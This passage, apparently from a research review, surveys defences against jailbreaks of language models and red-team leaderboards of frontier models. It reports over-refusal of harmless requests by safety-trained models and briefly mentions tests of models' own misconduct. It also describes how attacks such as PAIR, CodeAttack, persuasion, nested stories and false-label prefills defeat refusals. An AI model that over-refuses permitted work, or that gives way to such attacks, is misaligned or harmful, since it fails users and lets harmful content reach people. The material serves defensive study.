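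The harmful training conversations came from five methods that spread a request over several turns. The table shows how often models stayed safe on three collections of multi-turn attacks that were not used in training. Human attackers wrote the attacks in one of these collections, MHJ. The last column shows refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious.

| Model and training | MultiBreak | CoSafe | MHJ | Harmless requests refused |
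|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added training | 59.8% | 84.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.0% | 88.5% | 55.1% | 14.0% |
| ShallowDefend, label checked by a program | 96.6% | 98.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| ShallowDefend, reply scored by a judge | 99.2% | 99.0% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B, no added training | 23.8% | 82.6% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.6% | 88.5% | 35.6% | 17.6% |
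| ShallowDefend, label checked by a program | 97.6% | 99.3% | 75.2% | 26.4% |
| ShallowDefend, reply scored by a judge | 92.8% | 98.4% | 63.1% | 16.8% |

The protection extends to new multi-turn attacks, and on Qwen it is much stronger than ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations provided. On Llama, however, the version with the program-checked label was only 3.4 points safer than ordinary fine-tuning against the human-written attacks, and it refused more harmless requests. Over-refusal at least doubled in all four cases. The harmless training conversations came from a general chat dataset, so the models may have seen too few innocent requests that look suspicious, of the kind WildJailbreak deliberately includes.

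The researchers also tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them. When they removed the label but kept the assessment and the same training data, Llama was less safe against human-written attacks than before any training. Removing the assessment did much less harm. Committing to a decision therefore seems to protect the model more than thinking about the request, which supports the claim that early tokens control the rest of the answer. When the researchers forced the label to "refuse", even an untrained model always gave a safe reply.

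An attacker who can write the start of the model's answer might exploit the same dependence by supplying a false label, because changing the label could also make the reply unsafe. Training made replies more resistant to false labels but did not remove the effect.

### Learning to refuse without the refusal direction

Some defences try to reproduce what attacks do inside a model instead of collecting the attacks. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) argue that most attacks work by suppressing the refusal direction. They measured how four kinds of attack shifted activations, on average, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacks were suffixes found by search, PAIR, role-play prompts evolved by a program, and handwritten templates. All four shifts pointed partly against the refusal direction.

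A follow-up test restored the refusal signal in successful attacks to its average level for plain harmful requests. Success rates fell sharply for all four attacks on all three models. This comes close to the experiment needed to separate a shared cause from a shared remedy, because it returns the signal to its usual level and no higher. The result favours a shared cause, at least for these four families. However, the usual level was an average over many requests, so some attacks may have ended up with a stronger signal than their own plain request would produce. The test also left out encoded requests.

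The result seems to conflict with the measurements in *HARC*, where PAIR left the refusal signal high on a Llama model. Token position may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues measured at the last token of the user's turn, close to where Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction rather than a refusal direction. PAIR did suppress the harmfulness signal in *HARC*. The "refusal feature" that Yu and colleagues describe may therefore largely represent harmfulness.

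Their method, ReFAT, trains a model to refuse harmful requests while holding this signal at its average for harmless ones. Suppose a model has two activations per token, with harmful requests at (3, 2) and harmless ones at (1, 1), and the first number is the signal. Holding it at 1 moves the harmful requests to (1, 2). Only the second number now separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so training strengthens the model's use of it. An attack that later suppresses the first number should then do less damage.

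Ordinary adversarial training has to search for real attacks, and finding one can take thousands of runs of the model. ReFAT replaces the search with a change to the model's activations, which takes little compute and which the program recalculates as the model learns. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT consistently made various attacks less successful on all three models while preserving abilities such as question answering.

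This shows that a model can learn to refuse without its main refusal signal, which is expected if several directions can control refusal. It is weaker evidence that attacks succeed by suppressing that signal. Fine-tuning on the same refusals while removing a random direction would show how much the choice of direction matters.

### Linking harmfulness to refusal

The measurements in *HARC* suggested that a model may detect harm without refusing, or be ready to refuse without detecting harm. Its training method therefore tries to make the two signals appear together. For each harmful prompt, training reduces

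loss = max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_refusal)

where each *p* is the cosine similarity between the activations and one of the directions, and *m* is the level that both should reach. In an invented example with *m* = 0.5, a role-play prompt has a harmfulness signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training raises the refusal signal. It applies the same penalty to the first 32 tokens of the answer, and penalises both signals when they appear on harmless prompts. Another term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to what they were before.

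The formula adds two separate penalties, so it doesn't directly make refusal depend on harmfulness. The researchers acknowledge that this link forms indirectly. After training, the refusal and harmfulness directions had become much more similar in the targeted layers.

The training data paired harmful requests with refusals, and the evaluation covered four attacks. The explanation was based partly on two of them, PAIR and CodeAttack, so the other two, persuasion and stories nested inside stories, are better tests of it.

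| Model and training | Persuasion | Nested stories | PAIR | CodeAttack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added training | 65.5% | 24.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.7% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| HARC | 1.0% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no added training | 72.8% | 63.7% | 74.8% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.5% | 9.0% | 15.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
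| HARC | 4.0% | 1.0% | 14.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data achieved most of the improvement on Llama, cutting the success rate of persuasion from 65.5% to 3.7%. HARC's clearest advantage is that it reduced persuasion's success without over-refusal, and its refusal rate on a second set of harmless requests also stayed near or below the original. But the difference in over-refusal could be largely due to the term in HARC's training that preserves harmless answers, which ordinary fine-tuning lacked, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of linking the two signals.

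RepBend, a rival method that also reshapes activations, shows why over-refusal matters. In the same tests, it had the lowest average attack success rate on Qwen, 1.9%, but it refused every harmless request on both over-refusal tests.

CodeAttack is a useful test of this explanation. Before the training, it left both signals close to those of harmless requests, so the training had little to strengthen. If the explanation is right, HARC should do worst against CodeAttack, and it did. After the training, CodeAttack prompts still produced activations similar to those of harmless prompts. But ordinary fine-tuning also failed against CodeAttack, and made it more successful. Requests disguised as code may be hard to counter by training on refusals of plain requests, whatever happens to the two signals.

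The method also worked on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. CodeAttack's success rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2%, and every other attack's rate fell below 1%. Anyone who can retrain the model can undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples. The researchers did not test the method against attackers who know how it works.

### Simulating jailbreaks without examples

*Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a defence that learns from simulated jailbreaks. It starts from the activations of harmful requests that a model refuses and moves away from them in several directions to find states in which the model would comply, without prior information about what jailbreaks look like. A second step trains a steering mechanism to push these states back towards refusal while leaving harmless requests alone. The two steps alternate,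 so the mechanism keeps training on new simulated attacks. It corrects activations while the model runs, so it supplements safety training rather than replacing it.

Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six well-known jailbreak families, although the training used no examples from those families. As training went on, the simulated states also covered more of the activation region that real jailbreaks occupy.

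If this holds up, researchers may be able to find what attacks have in common using only harmful requests and access to the model's activations, without a large collection of jailbreaks. They would still need a collection to check the result, preferably one with attacks that were unknown when the method was designed. A low attack success rate alone doesn't show that the simulation found a shared cause rather than just a shared remedy. The growing overlap with real jailbreaks is more informative because it compares the simulated states with the effects of real attacks.

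Defences built on internal signals have also failed against attackers who adapt to them, as *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* found with hardened models.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI's safe-completion training changes how a model should respond to a risky request. Yuan and colleagues argue that refusal training makes a model judge a prompt by its apparent intent, and an attacker can disguise their real intent. In their example, the reasoning model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a firework compound but refused when they asked for the same details in slightly more suspicious wording.

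The approach also bears on competing objectives, because it rewards answers that are both safe and helpful instead of setting refusal against helpfulness.

Helpfulness and safety can still conflict, since the reward is the product of the two scores. Suppose a borderline answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, and a safe alternative scores 0.5 and 1. The borderline answer earns 0.54 and the safe one 0.50, so training would favour the riskier answer. How often this happens depends on how steeply the safety score falls for minor violations.

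Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe when the intent was plainly harmless or malicious, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. It was also a little more helpful on harmless requests, so the gain in safety did not come from over-refusal.

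People compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model's unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous than the refusal model's.

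These prompts came from ordinary use, not from a collection of jailbreaks. They test whether a model can handle unclear intent, which past-tense questions exploit, but they barely test resistance to suffixes or role-play. Trying two attacks from Wei and colleagues, the eager opening and the ban on refusal phrases, on the matched pair of models would directly test the competing-objectives explanation. If those attacks work by setting helpfulness against refusal, the safe-completion model should resist them better. The ban on refusal phrases should lose most of its effect, because the model can give a general, harmless answer without them.

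### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Before reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues also train the model to reason about the relevant safety policy, so it learns more than a list of examples. Research at Anthropic suggests that this could affect how well the training generalizes. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how often the models themselves misbehaved, rather than how well they resisted jailbreaks.

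Training Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its misconduct in a test using fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so it carried over less well than training on the reasons for good behavior.

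Training on similar cases failed to generalize, and much the same happens when developers train against one family of jailbreaks. It is less clear that teaching reasons would help as much against attackers. Many jailbreaks give the model a reason to comply, such as research or a fictional emergency, and a model that responds to reasons might be easier to persuade. Researchers could train one copy of a model on jailbreaks paired with refusals and another on explanations of why such requests are dangerous. Testing both on a family of attacks that neither had seen would show which kind of training works on new attacks.

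### Known attacks on frontier models

Companies don't publish enough about their training to show which of these lessons they use, but outsiders can test the finished products. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did so in July for the nonprofit FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums, and adapted them because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts in circulation. A program combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced attacker designed 500 more.

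The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each domain. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
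| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

Known techniques therefore still broke some frontier models easily, while other models withstood every combination tested. The standard for a universal jailbreak is high, so a model with none may still give harmful answers to some of the attacks. All the attacks were static, meaning they did not change in response to the model's answers.

The results are for whole products, including filters, so they can't be credited to safety training alone. When Timm and colleagues sent the plain requests to Claude Fable 5, the service blocked every one before the model produced any text, so the test shows very little about what Fable 5 itself has learned. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the service blocked most biological and cyber requests but at most about 20% in any other domain. Something else, possibly the model's training or a filter that checks its answers, must have stopped many of the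 attacks in those other domains.

The results in biology suggest that filters matter. The services for Gemini and Grok blocked more than 80% of plain biological requests, and the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either model. It found some in all four other domains, where the services blocked far fewer requests. But developers may also have put more safety training into biology, so these results don't separate the effect of filters from the effect of training. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing the safeguards of frontier models, Davies attributes most of the recent gains in robustness to targeted work by companies, including filters and extra training, and not to models becoming more capable.

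When asked to classify the plain requests, the four systems either labelled as harmful or blocked all but one of 1,440, so failure to recognise harm in the plain requests doesn't explain the weak results. The jailbreaks must either have hidden the harm or kept the models from acting on it. The leaderboard doesn't measure over-refusal, but Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines refusals under common attacks with answers to harmless requests.

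Adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested static methods of disguising a request in roughly 50,000 attempts per model, and only 0.17% succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A program that searched for better prompts as it went succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts, depending on the model. Resistance can also weaken between versions. One-shot persuasion worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 but 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

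A model can resist known attacks in a test and still be vulnerable to a serious unknown one. A month before FAR.AI's test, the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic dealt with the problem.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests newer models with attacks from public contests and keeps its test prompts private so that developers can't train on them. In tests about chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts at 1.4% each would succeed at least once about half the time.
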